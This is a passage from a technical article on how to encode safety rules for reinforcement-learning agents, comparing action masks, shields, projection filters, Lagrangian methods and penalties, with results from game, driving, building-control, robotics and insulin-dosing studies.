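Unlike a penalty or a constrained MDP, a mask or shield can keep blocking forbidden actions after training. But it only works if a program can determine which actions are forbidden whenever the agent chooses one, both in the simulator and in real settings such as a hospital ward or a road.

### What a mask does to four actions

A policy network gives each action a score *l*, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

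$$\pi(a_i) = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

To mask an action, a programmer replaces its score with a huge negative number, such as −100 million, before this step. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions that each have a score of 1. Suppose action 3 is forbidden, and the agent picks action 1 and receives a reward of 1. The last two rows show which way training then moves each score.

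| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 (forbidden) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without a mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Probability with a mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Change in score without a mask | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Change in score with a mask | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

With the mask, training does not change the forbidden action's score. Huang and Ontañón prove that the masked update is still a correct policy gradient for the masked policy.

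The programmer has to apply the mask both when choosing the action and when calculating the update. In a test that left the mask out of the update, the policy changed much more abruptly during training, and on the largest map the agent needed 49% of its training time to master the task instead of 18%.

### Masks against penalties for invalid moves

The test was a simple strategy game in which the agent earned points by sending a worker to harvest resources. Each turn, the agent had to select a map square containing one of its own units. There were usually two such squares, so a random choice was valid 12.5% of the time on a 4 × 4 map but about 0.35% on a 24 × 24 map. The table gives the average return at the end of training.

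| Training method | 4 × 4 map | 10 × 10 map | 16 × 16 map | 24 × 24 map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| No mask or penalty | 30.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Penalty of 0.01 | 40 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Penalty of 0.1 | 30 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Penalty of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

By the end of training, most of the penalised agents selected almost no invalid squares, but on the larger maps they hadn't learned the task and harvested almost nothing, much like the cars that learned to stay parked.

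In this game an invalid move achieves nothing, so the agent has no reason to make one. But an expert's rule often forbids an action that would increase the agent's reward, such as giving insulin that would bring a later reading into range. The experiment therefore shows that masks speed up learning, but it doesn't test how well a penalty deters such actions.

### How an action becomes unlikely where it is needed

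*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) identifies one reason why agents learn badly without a mask. In Craftax, a game of exploring dungeons and making tools, the action "descend" works only on a staircase. An untrained agent tries it elsewhere, wastes a turn each time, and learns to give it a lower score. The same network calculates the scores for every situation, so the score for descending on a staircase also falls, before the agent has reached one.

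Their theorem covers policies in which the score of action *a* in state *s* is φ(s)ᵀw_a, where φ(s) is a list of features describing the state and w_a is a list of weights for the action. Let s* be a state the agent hasn't visited, in which the action is valid. The theorem has two conditions. In every state the agent does visit, the action must be invalid and worse than the best valid action. The features of s* must also overlap with those of the visited states, in the sense that the following quantity is positive:

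$$\kappa = \eta\,\phi(s^*)^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\pi(a\mid s)\,|A(s,a)|\,\phi(s)\big]$$

Here η is the step size and A(s, a) is the action's advantage, the difference between its expected return and the policy's average in that state. Each update lowers the action's score in s* by κ. If these reductions add up to *K* and there are *n* actions, then:

$$\pi(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K}}{n}$$

The bound holds because the changes in each row of the table of four actions add up to zero, so the average score stays the same. The sum of the exponentials of *n* scores is never smaller than *n* times the exponential of their average, so an action whose score has fallen by *K* can have a probability of at most e^(−K)/n. Craftax has 43 actions, so each starts with a probability of 2.3%. A *K* of 5.45 is enough to push that below one in 10,000.

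A wasted turn is enough to cause this suppression, and a penalty speeds it up by making the advantage more negative, which increases κ. This matters for emergency treatments that are vital for a few patients but wrong for most. An agent that is penalized for giving concentrated glucose to patients with normal readings could learn to avoid the treatment before it encounters a patient with severely low glucose.

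Designers often add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the probabilities spread out. The theorem shows that this bonus eventually stops the suppression, but the guaranteed minimum probability can be tiny. With a maximum reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a bonus weight of 0.01, that minimum is e^(−10,000), though the actual probability may be much higher.

The proof also assumes that the features stay fixed, whereas a neural network changes them during training. The experiments suggest that suppression happens anyway. In Craftax, the probability of descending on a staircase fell below one in 10,000 within 50 million frames and stayed under 1% for more than 100 million frames. Suppression mostly delayed learning in this case, since the agent recovered and reached a final return of 43.9, compared with 45.6 for an agent trained with a mask.

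### Using a masked policy without its mask

A simulator can supply a perfect mask because it contains the full state of the game, but a robot or a hospital may have no such source. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore tested their trained Craftax agents with and without the true mask.

| Training method | Return with the true mask | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| No mask | 43.9 | 43.9 |
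| Mask and validity classifier | 48.8 | 43.2, using a learned mask |

The agent trained with only a mask failed completely without it, because the mask had removed every invalid action and the network never had to learn when an action was valid. In the third version, extra outputs of the network learned to predict the true mask, and these predictions replaced it after training. Training gave more weight to prediction errors that would change what the agent did. With a standard method that lacked this weighting, the return with the learned mask was only 21.2.

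The classifier was correct about 99% of the time. That is accurate enough for a game, but a learned mask sometimes allows a forbidden action, so it can't guarantee that a hard constraint is met.

Huang and Ontañón found a milder effect when they removed their mask. Their agents still earned between 17 and 34 of a possible 40 points, and did worst on the larger maps. Their mask covered only the choice of units, so the agents had practised avoiding other kinds of invalid move, which may explain some of the difference.

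Sometimes the rule is known, but the program can't read the state the rule refers to. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent Sudoku boards as images of handwritten digits, along with the rule that no digit may repeat in a row or column. The agent learned to read the digits from feedback on whether each move broke the rule, and built its mask from what it read. In 16 puzzle tasks, it broke a rule in 0.1% to 6.1% of training episodes. A Lagrangian method broke a rule in at least 99.9% of episodes on 14 of the tasks. But the masked agent also had to break the rules at first to learn, and nothing guarantees that it will read the next image correctly.

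### Building a shield from a rule and a model

To enforce a rule about a forbidden state, a shield has to predict where each action could lead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how to compute such a shield.

Their example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. When the inflow valve is open, 1 to 2 litres enter each second. Up to 1 litre leaves each second whether the valve is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds.

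The designer writes these requirements in temporal logic, and a program converts them into an automaton that tracks, for example, how long ago the valve moved. The designer also supplies a coarse model of the tank, which must include every possible change in water level but doesn't need to include how likely each one is.

The program then combines the two into a game with 602 states, in which the agent chooses the valve position and an opponent chooses the flow. It starts with all the states that satisfy the rule and repeatedly removes any state in which every valve position could lead to a violation or a removed state, until no more can be removed. The shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to one of the remaining states.

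The finished shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Opening it commits the system to three seconds of inflow at up to 2 litres a second, which could raise 93 litres to 99 but 94 litres to 100. This limit was calculated in less than a second rather than written into the rule. Agents with the shield learned an efficient policy sooner than agents without one.

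When some risk is unavoidable, a shield can instead allow actions whose risk is below a threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* defines the risk of an action as:

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s')$$

*P* is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and p_min is the probability of a later violation if the agent behaves as safely as possible from then on. The threshold applies to each decision, so the risks can add up. An agent that takes a new 1% risk at each of 100 decisions has a 63% chance of at least one violation. The threshold therefore has to be much lower than the risk an expert would accept for a whole drive or hospital stay.

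### Filtering before or after the choice

A shield can mask forbidden actions before the policy chooses, or replace a forbidden choice afterwards. Replacing the choice afterwards works with any learning algorithm and with a policy that is already trained, so a hospital could add its own shield to a supplier's system.

Replacing actions makes it less clear what the agent should learn. Suppose the policy proposes 4 units of insulin, the shield changes the dose to zero, and the next glucose reading is in range. If training credits the reward to the 4 units, the policy will keep proposing them. If training penalises the proposal, the policy will propose it less often but may not stop. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

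The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield selects the first safe one. In a grid world with a moving opponent, only one agent found the best route. It ranked three actions and received no penalty for blocked ones.

### Projection for continuous actions

A robot's speed or a car's acceleration can take any value in a range, so a program can't list the forbidden actions one by one. Projection, which picks the nearest permitted action instead, has a simple formula when the rule is a single linear limit, gᵀa ≤ h:

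$$a_{\text{safe}} = a - \frac{\max(0,\ g^{\top}a - h)}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g$$

Suppose a robot's hand must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person and is now 0.9 metres away, leaving a margin of 0.4 metres. A control barrier function, a common way to limit the hand's approach speed, ties that limit to the remaining margin. If the hand may approach at half the margin per second, its limit is 0.2 m/s. The person is in the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the policy proposes a velocity of (0.5, 0.5) m/s, which would bring the hand closer at 0.7 m/s. This exceeds the limit by 0.5 m/s, so the safety filter subtracts 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) from the proposed velocity and sends (0.2, 0.1) m/s to the motors.

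The speed limit shrinks as the hand gets closer, so the hand slows down smoothly instead of stopping abruptly at the boundary. But this calculation assumes the person stands still. If the person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, even a motionless hand breaks the limit, and the robot would have to back away.

### What breaks a shield

The guarantee holds only if the real system stays within the model. If the tank's valve could let in 3 litres a second instead of 2, opening it at 93 litres could raise the level to 102. In the construction that Alshiekh and colleagues describe, once the water level changes in a way the model excludes, the game counts as won and the shield allows every action from then on, so a hospital would want an alarm for such changes.

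Someone also has to write the model, which takes expertise that most reinforcement learning researchers lack. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* cites this as one reason for the limited use of shields. Its software generates models automatically, but only for its own grid worlds. It also has to list every state individually, which restricts it to small problems.

Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, do without the model by recording each catastrophic combination of state and action and never allowing it again. A fleet of cars could share the list, so that no car repeats another's mistake. But each mistake has to happen once before it can be blocked, and it can be hard to identify. If a crash became unavoidable five seconds before impact, blocking the last action before impact won't prevent the next crash. The researchers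 assume that the agent is told which action was the mistake, for example by accident investigators.

Even with a correct model, an agent may not know which state the system is in. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, give the example of turning on a light, which is safe unless there is a gas leak. Their shield tracks all the states that fit the observations so far and allows an action only if it is safe in every one of them. The shield needs to know which state changes are possible, but not their probabilities.

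This makes the shield cautious. If a glucose sensor can read up to 20% too high, a reading of 83 could mean a true value just below 70, so a shield that enforces the insulin rule must block correction doses at any reading below 84. In one task that Carr and colleagues tested, the shield blocked moves that had only a tiny chance of causing a collision, and it barely improved the agent's performance.

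In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) found that caution can hurt performance in a two-player version of the computer game Snake, where each snake tries to eat its own apples first. A strict shield kept its snake away from apples whenever there was a slight risk of a collision, which gave the opponent time to win.

Their shield calculates risks during play, looking a fixed number of steps ahead. Looking 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, but the time grew exponentially with the number of steps. A shorter look-ahead is faster but may let the snake enter a corridor where every exit is dangerous. The shield may also not finish calculating before the snake has to turn, so the researchers recommend the method only where the agent can safely wait.

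When no safe action remains, the shield in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* allows the least risky actions, while Shperberg and colleagues switch to a default policy. The default for a slow robot could be to stop, but withholding treatment from a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing is also dangerous, so clinicians would have to choose the default there.

### Removing the shield after training

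An agent might learn a safety rule by violating it, but a shield prevents those violations. Könighofer and colleagues trained one Snake agent without a shield and three with one. Two of the shielded agents lost 100 points for every action the shield blocked. All four then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one.

| Training method | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
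| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalty for blocked actions | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, penalty for blocked actions | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, all four agents did about equally well. With it off, the agent trained without a shield did best. The penalties helped, but the agents trained with a shield still did worse. The researchers suggest that these penalties are harder to learn from because they apply to actions that might lead to a collision several moves later.

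Carr and colleagues had more success by removing the shield gradually. They counted violations over 5,000 episodes and averaged the counts across six tasks. After training, agents that had never had a shield broke the rule 1,023 times, compared with 502 times for agents whose shield was switched off suddenly partway through training and 5 times for those whose shield was removed gradually.

The two results are compatible. The Snake agents lost their shield only for the test. The agents in the other study kept training as their shield faded, so they experienced some violations and could learn from them. They broke the rule 27 times during training, compared with 3,153 times for agents without a shield. The agents that kept their shield never broke the rule during or after training.

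### A learned driver above a planner with fixed rules

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues split their driving system into two parts because rare accidents make the return too variable to learn from. The learned policy chooses goals, called Desires. These are a target speed, a position across the lanes, and whether to give way to, go ahead of, or keep clear of each nearby vehicle. A planner that does not learn then finds the path that best fits these goals.

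The planner represents a path as ten points, 0.1 seconds apart. Its hard constraints forbid any point off the road, or close to where another vehicle is predicted to be at about the same time. Everything else is a cost to minimise. For example, giving way means reaching the crossing point at least half a second after the other vehicle. If the car would arrive only 0.2 seconds after it, the cost is 0.3. Even if the learned policy's output is reckless, the planner won't choose a path that breaks a hard constraint.

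This protection depends on predicting other drivers correctly. The path also covers only one second, but a car travelling at 16 m/s needs 1.6 seconds to stop even if it brakes at 10 m/s². Unless the planner checks that the car can still stop after that second, it could accept a path that ends just before an unavoidable crash.

The researchers tested the system in a simulator, on a stretch of road where vehicles from both sides have to merge across each other. They used proprietary software and called the test a demonstration. They published videos but did not report a collision rate.

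A formal safe-distance rule can supply the missing check. The formula of Maierhofer and colleagues assumes that the following car holds its speed during its reaction time *t*. A filter has to account for the acceleration *a* that it is about to permit:

$$v_f\,t + \tfrac{1}{2}a\,t^2 + \frac{(v_f + a\,t)^2}{2b_f} - \frac{v_l^2}{2b_l} < \text{gap}$$

Two cars are travelling at 130 km/h with a gap of 15 metres, and the same braking values and reaction time of 0.3 seconds as before. The original formula requires 14 metres, so the follower complies. If the policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s², the new condition requires 16.2 metres, and projection reduces the acceleration to about 0.9 m/s². Full braking is always available as a safe action if the filter repeats this check every 0.3 seconds, the brakes perform as assumed and no one cuts in. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model that Shalev-Shwartz,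 Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017, includes the same allowance for acceleration.

### Dose limits and safety stops in use

An insulin pump needs a similar look-ahead because insulin keeps working for hours. Suppose one unit lowers a patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL, the reading is 190, and one unit from an earlier dose is still active. Without more insulin, glucose should settle at 150. Two more units would lower the prediction to 70, so if a learned policy proposes 3, a filter should reduce the dose to 2. A rule that only bans insulin below 70 would allow all 3, and glucose would fall to 30.

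The limit is reliable only if the estimate of the patient's insulin sensitivity is accurate. If one unit actually lowers glucose by 50, the filtered dose brings the patient down to 40. The pump can't remove insulin it has delivered, and stopping delivery only prevents the fall from getting worse. The patient then needs carbohydrate, which most pumps can't give.

Of these designs, dose limits have the longest record in medical care. Commercial insulin pumps have for years been able to suspend delivery when glucose is low or about to become low, and clinical trials have found that this reduces the time patients spend with low glucose. Factories also use speed limits and protective stops on robots that work near people, usually in a safety controller separate from the program that plans the movement. But most of these pumps and robots run conventional control programs. A learned policy may propose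 unsafe actions more often or in more unusual situations, so it could depend on the filter far more than they do.

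## Choosing between the encodings and combining them

Studies that replace a penalty with a shield often also change the reward, the network or the length of training, so a better result may have little to do with the encoding. A few studies keep most of these fixed. The most careful one concerns a fairly low-stakes rule, keeping rooms at a comfortable temperature.

### One comfort rule, encoded five ways

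*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) uses a public competition in which one program must control the heating and ventilation of buildings it has not encountered before. The program adjusts airflow, valves and water temperature every five minutes. Lower scores are better, with weights of 0.6 for discomfort, 0.2 for energy cost and 0.2 for carbon emissions. The rule was that every zone of the building must stay within its comfort band.

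The researchers first used a planner with no learning. It predicted each zone's temperature five minutes ahead with a simple heat model and searched for the best settings. With the hard constraint, it picked the cheapest settings that kept every zone in its band. With the soft constraint, it could let a zone leave its band for a penalty of *w* per degree. Everything else was identical. The table gives scores in thousandths, with the part due to discomfort in brackets.

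| Constraint | 30 training scenarios | 48 unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 8.50 (0.16) | 11.06 (0.59) |
| Soft, *w* = 100,000 | 8.50 (0.16) | 11.06 (0.59) |
| Soft, *w* = 10,000 | 8.48 (0.16) | 11.49 (1.10) |
| Soft, *w* = 3,000 | 9.14 (1.04) | 52.97 (44.75) |
| Soft, *w* = 1,000 | 142.2 (137.5) | 630.9 (629.0) |

With a large enough weight, the soft constraint matches the hard one, as the theory of exact penalties predicts. The table also gives an estimate of the shadow price, which is the saving in energy and carbon per unit of extra discomfort. On the training buildings, lowering *w* from 10,000 to 3,000 saved 0.22 thousandths in energy and carbon and added 1.47 thousandths of unweighted discomfort, so the shadow price is about 0.15. The competition weights discomfort at 0.6, about four times as high, so obeying the rule is worth the extra energy and carbon.

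However, the shadow price differs between buildings. A weight of 10,000 was the best choice on the training buildings but scored 3.9% worse than the hard constraint on the unseen ones. The gap was 11.6% in Phoenix and 4.9% in Minneapolis, and there was none in Atlanta, Denver or Singapore. A weight of 3,000 scored 7.5% worse than the hard constraint in training, which a developer might have accepted, but 379% worse on the unseen buildings.

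Some discomfort remained even with the hard constraint. The constraint applied to the predicted temperature, which could be wrong, and when no setting could keep a zone within its band, the planner chose the setting with the smallest violation.

### When a network has to learn the rule

Chen and colleagues then used PPO to train three versions of a neural network that chooses each zone's airflow and heating. The first used the competition's score as its reward, which amounts to a fixed penalty for discomfort. The second, a Lagrangian version, raised the discomfort weight while violations exceeded a target. The third used the heat model to project each action onto the nearest one that should keep the zone in its band. The table gives the total score on held-out scenarios in thousandths, with discomfort in brackets.

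| Training steps | Fixed penalty | Lagrangian | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.3 (21.9) | 93.2 (21.3) | 61.4 (0.14) |
| 400,000 | 49.9 (5.7) | 46.6 (2.2) | 43.7 (0.10) |
| 1.2 million | 48.7 (10.1) | 37.8 (0.6) | 40.0 (0.12) |
| 3 million | 47.1 (21.2) | 28.0 (1.6) | 57.2 (0.13) |

The fixed penalty was well above the shadow price, yet after 3 million steps discomfort was almost as high as at the first test. Chen and colleagues suspect that the reward was too vague. All the zones shared one reward value per step, so a violation in one zone barely changed it.

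The Lagrangian version ended with the best score. Its multiplier rose to 50 in one run and 61 in the other, which made the discomfort weight roughly 200 times the shadow price measured with the planner. In theory a multiplier should settle near the shadow price, but a learning agent may need a much larger one before the rule has a clear effect on its reward. The Lagrangian version still ended with about 12 times as much discomfort as projection.

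Projection kept discomfort low from the start, but energy use and emissions began to rise after about 1.3 million steps. The researchers haven't found the cause. One possibility is that PPO credited the network's proposed action, although the building received the corrected one.

These results come from one simulator, with only three runs per method up to 400,000 steps and two beyond that. The tests covered one week in each of four scenarios. At 400,000 steps, the total scores of individual runs overlapped across methods, and only the differences in discomfort were clear.

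All the learned policies did much worse than the planner on the competition's hidden buildings. The planner with the hard constraint scored 11.9 (lower is better), while after 1.2 million steps the Lagrangian policy scored 35.4, projection 49.9 and the fixed penalty 58.5. A team with a model good enough for projection should therefore check whether it needs a learned policy.

### Robots rewarded for crossing a safety limit

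Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, set up tasks in which an agent that followed its path perfectly would always break the safety rule. In one simulation, a wheeled robot had to follow a path that swings 2.5 metres to each side but stay within 1.8 metres of the centre. In another, a quadrotor drone had to fly a vertical loop that goes half a metre above a 3-metre ceiling.

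Their own method uses projection. It first trains a backup policy to return the robot quickly to a small region where a simple controller is known to be safe. At every step, the projection allows only actions after which the backup policy can still return the robot to that region. The table compares this method with others, based on ten training runs per method and 1,000 test episodes per run.

| Method | Wheeled robot: safe episodes | Wheeled robot: sideways error | Drone: safe episodes | Drone: position error |
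|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| High penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Filter based on a control barrier function | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Projection, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Projection, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

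The agent trained with the high penalty was almost as safe as the one using the filter based on a control barrier function, and it followed the path more closely. In the drone task, that filter could adjust only the thrust and not the rotation, so the drone had fewer ways to stay below the ceiling. A poor filter can therefore reduce performance more than a well-chosen penalty does. But a penalty doesn't guarantee safety, and someone has to find the right size for it.

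The constrained methods, Lagrangian and CPO, did badly on safety partly because a whole episode counted as unsafe in the test if a single step went over the limit, whereas these methods usually limit an average.

Two other studies support using filters when the rule has to hold at every step. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compared an override with a Lagrangian penalty using the same one-step safety check. The penalised agent had a violation rate of up to 35.4% on a simulated quadrotor, while the override allowed no violations. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), constrained methods often earned a higher return than the shield, but with some violations.

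The benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues is the most useful for choosing between types of filter. They tested replacement, projection and masking with five learning algorithms and ten runs of each, on a pendulum and a simplified quadrotor. None of the three filters allowed a violation. On average, replacing an unsafe action with a random safe one earned the most reward. Projection did worse, partly because it puts the system at the edge of what is allowed, which can leave few safe actions at the next step. Small rounding errors also sometimes left the projection with no solution.

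Yun and colleagues got much better results from projection, perhaps because their training method accounts for the correction when it updates the policy. In the building study, the correction was part of the environment, and PPO's updates didn't account for it. The tasks also differ, so this comparison doesn't establish why the results differed.

### How far ahead a filter has to look

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to drive through a simulated city without entering squares occupied by pedestrians. On one map, the agent had a 30% chance at each step of being forced to repeat its previous move, so braking or turning at the last moment could fail. A standard shield checked only the next square, while the paper's shield learned to estimate whether the whole drive to the next intersection would be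 safe.

All the methods learned to reach the goal on this map, but during training the new shield had 75% fewer violations than the one-step shield, 79% fewer than a reward penalty and 80% fewer than a Lagrangian method. When the researchers trained the new shield's safety estimates in advance, the reductions were 98% or 99%.

On a larger map, the one-step shield and the penalty both led to few violations, but neither consistently produced an agent that reached the goal. The Lagrangian agent reached it, but with about six times as many violations as the new shield. A low violation count can therefore mean either that an agent has learned the rule or that it has failed to learn the task.

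In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) combined a reward for keeping a safe distance with a table of permitted actions for motorway driving. For example, if the car ahead is too close but the one behind is not, the table forbids accelerating or holding speed. They tested the system in the CARLA simulator, including drives in which nearby cars forced their way into the lane.

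| Method | Two lanes: no collision | Two lanes with forced cut-ins: no collision | Motorway exit: no collision | Motorway exit: exit taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty | 8.6% | 5.0% | 62.1% | 0.0% |
| Lagrangian | 96.9% | 37.9% | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| Rule-based driver takes over | 89.1% | 78.1% | 97.8% | 0.1% |
| Check on each action | 100% | 38.0% | 99.7% | 42.3% |
| Combined system | 100% | 92.9% | 100% | 80.2% |

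The system with the rule-based driver rarely crashed near the exit, but it almost never took the exit. Checking each action worked in ordinary traffic and failed when other cars cut in. These methods also differed in their rewards and inputs, so the encoding explains only part of the difference in their results.

One weakness of masks is that they must permit at least one action, even when every action might be unsafe. For example, when the cars ahead and behind are both too close and the next lane is occupied, the combined system's table permits only holding speed. In three-lane traffic with forced cut-ins, the combined system crashed in 13.4% of drives.

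In a different driving study, *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) estimated reward and safety cost separately and looked for updates that improved both. The agent had no collisions in 600 km of simulated driving. That is encouraging, but even a driver who crashes once every 2,000 km, the earlier estimate for a drunk teenager, would usually drive 600 km without a crash.

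None of the clinical studies described so far compares encodings this directly. The sepsis study with limits on oxygen and urine output comes closest. Its advice became plausible only after the researchers added a cost for going outside the range of the patient records. In medicine, an accurate model of the patient may matter more than the choice between a penalty and a constraint.

### Combining a filter with a penalty

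A common combination is a shield that also subtracts points whenever it has to step in. Suppose the policy proposes a forbidden action *a* and the shield carries out a permitted action *b* instead. If *G*(*b*) is the return that follows *b* and *p* is the penalty for triggering the shield, then:

$$\underbrace{G(b) - p}_{\text{proposing } a} \;<\; \underbrace{G(b)}_{\text{proposing } b} \qquad \text{for any } p > 0$$

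A penalty used alone has to outweigh whatever the agent gains by breaking the rule. With the shield, the agent gains nothing, because the shield blocks the forbidden action. In theory even a tiny penalty is then enough, provided the policy can propose *b* itself, so the designer doesn't need to know the shadow price.

In the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, adding a constant penalty of this kind gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, with both replacement and projection. On average, these agents also earned more reward than unprotected agents. In the Snake experiments by Könighofer and colleagues, the penalty had a small benefit of 13 extra wins in 1,000 games with the shield on.

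Too large a penalty could teach the agent to avoid any situation in which the shield might intervene, so a car might never merge, for example. The penalty also doesn't replace the shield, since the Snake agents trained this way still won fewer games without it. When Yun and colleagues removed the projection from their trained drone policy, no episode was safe.

They also trained the drone without the projection and added it afterwards. Every episode was safe, but the drone's tracking was 41% to 45% worse than when it had trained with the projection. In Snake, adding the shield only after training barely reduced performance. A filter that rarely changes the policy's choice can probably be added after training, but one that intervenes constantly should be on during training.

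A filter and a reward can also serve different purposes. Yan and colleagues tested their combined system in forced cut-ins with parts of it removed. When they removed the reward for keeping a safe distance, the share of drives without a collision fell only from 92.9% to 87.1%, but the average reward fell by more than half. When they removed the component that filters actions, which also contains separate networks for different sets of permitted actions, the share fell to 38.8%. The filter seems to provide most of the safety, and the reward seems to improve how the car drives within the filter's limits.

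Two layers give less protection than they appear to if they share a weakness, such as a camera that misses pedestrians.

### A procedure for choosing

These results suggest five questions to ask before training.

| Question | Answer | Encoding to consider |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of rule is it? | It forbids an action in a state the program can recognise | Mask or shield |
| | It forbids an outcome | Depends on whether a model exists |
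| | It limits a total or a sequence of events | Any, with a running total or timer in the state |
| Can a model predict which actions will break the rule? | Yes, and quickly enough | Shield or projection |
| | No | Constrained MDP or penalty, with no guarantee |
| Is some violation tolerable? | No | A filter that stays on in use |
| | Yes, up to a stated rate | Constrained MDP |
| | Yes, if the benefit is large enough | Penalty |
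| How often do violations occur in training? | Often | A penalty or multiplier can teach the rule |
| | Almost never | A filter, because the agent has too few examples |
| Will the rule change after training? | Yes | A filter with an editable threshold, or a policy that takes the limit as an input |
| | No | Any |

When the answers favor different encodings, the choice should usually follow the answer about tolerable violations. If no violation is tolerable but no filter is possible, the agent should only advise a person or leave the decision to another system.

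The sepsis rule against leaving a patient's very low blood pressure untreated is a clinical example. It forbids an action, so a filter needs only the patient's current reading and no model of the disease. The filter should read the pressure directly, since the program's patient groups may mix normal and low readings. But clinicians broke this rule in more than half the cases, sometimes perhaps with good reason, so an absolute block would go too far. A better filter would withhold the advice to give no treatment and leave the decision to the doctor. The hospital could change the filter's threshold without retraining the program. Violations are common in the records, so a penalty could also help in training if blood pressure is part of the state. The filter would still have the rule's gaps, such as counting 21 mL of fluid an hour as treatment.

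One example is the rule that a robot's hand must stay at least half a metre from any person. No violation is tolerable, and near-contacts are likely to be too rare in training to learn from, so projection suits this rule. Because the rule forbids an outcome, the filter needs a model of the arm and an upper limit on how fast people walk. The arm may work close to the distance limit all day, so it should train with the projection on and a small penalty for triggering it. If the required distance differs between factories, engineers can edit the filter, but they should check how well the policy still works. They also have to choose what the arm does when a person corners it and no permitted movement remains.

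The German following-distance rule needs two layers. A filter on acceleration can enforce the minimum gap from the braking formula, which is about 14 metres at 130 km/h. Fines at that speed begin at 32.5 metres, but courts allow for brief shortfalls after another car cuts in. For this longer distance, a constrained MDP could limit the share of time the car spends too close, with a timer in the state to allow for recent cut-ins. Cut-ins and short gaps are common enough in simulated traffic for the agent to learn from them. The legal distance differs between countries, so the policy should take it as an input, while the filter's braking values depend on the car and the road.

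### When a plain penalty is the right choice

A penalty suits a preference that experts would trade against other goals. Chen and colleagues showed this by rescoring their planner's results with lower weights on discomfort. Once the weight fell below the shadow price of about 0.15, breaking the rule was sometimes worthwhile. The best soft constraint beat the hard one by 1.8% at a weight of 0.06 and by 28% at 0.006. A glucose target range is also a preference that experts would trade in this way.

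A penalty also works when nobody can predict which actions will lead to a violation, as with outcomes that depend on months of treatment. A Lagrangian method doesn't require such predictions either, and may be better if experts can state an acceptable violation rate.

Sometimes no available action obeys the rule. For example, a cold building can't reach its comfort band in the first five minutes of the morning, so a hard constraint has no solution and needs a fallback. A penalty still ranks the available actions and favours the one with the smallest violation.

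Finally, a penalty may be enough when small violations do no harm. In the drone experiment, the highly penalised agents broke the ceiling rule in about 0.1% of 10,000 simulated flights, and the worst went 4 millimetres too high. If the real ceiling were 10 centimetres above the programmed one, none of those drones would have hit it.

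## Testing whether the trained policy obeys the rule

Before a hospital or road authority uses a trained system, someone has to accept or reject it. Developers often offer a high return as evidence, but a system can earn a high return while breaking safety rules. If each in-range reading earns 1 point and each violation of the insulin rule subtracts 3, an agent with 36 in-range readings and two forbidden doses has a return of 30, the same as an agent with 30 in-range readings and no violations.

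Clinical averages can mislead in the same way. In a second *MedGym* experiment, Wang and colleagues trained policies to treat low blood pressure, with a target of 65 to 80 mmHg. One policy, trained on a model of the whole population, treated ten new simulated patients. Their pressure averaged 78 mmHg, inside the target range, but was at or above 65 only 53% of the time.

### A separate violation rate for each rule

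A reviewer needs the number of times the system broke each rule, divided by the number of times the rule applied. The retrained AI Clinician's violation rate, for example, rises from 1.9% to about 12% when the denominator includes only decisions where one of the four rules applied.

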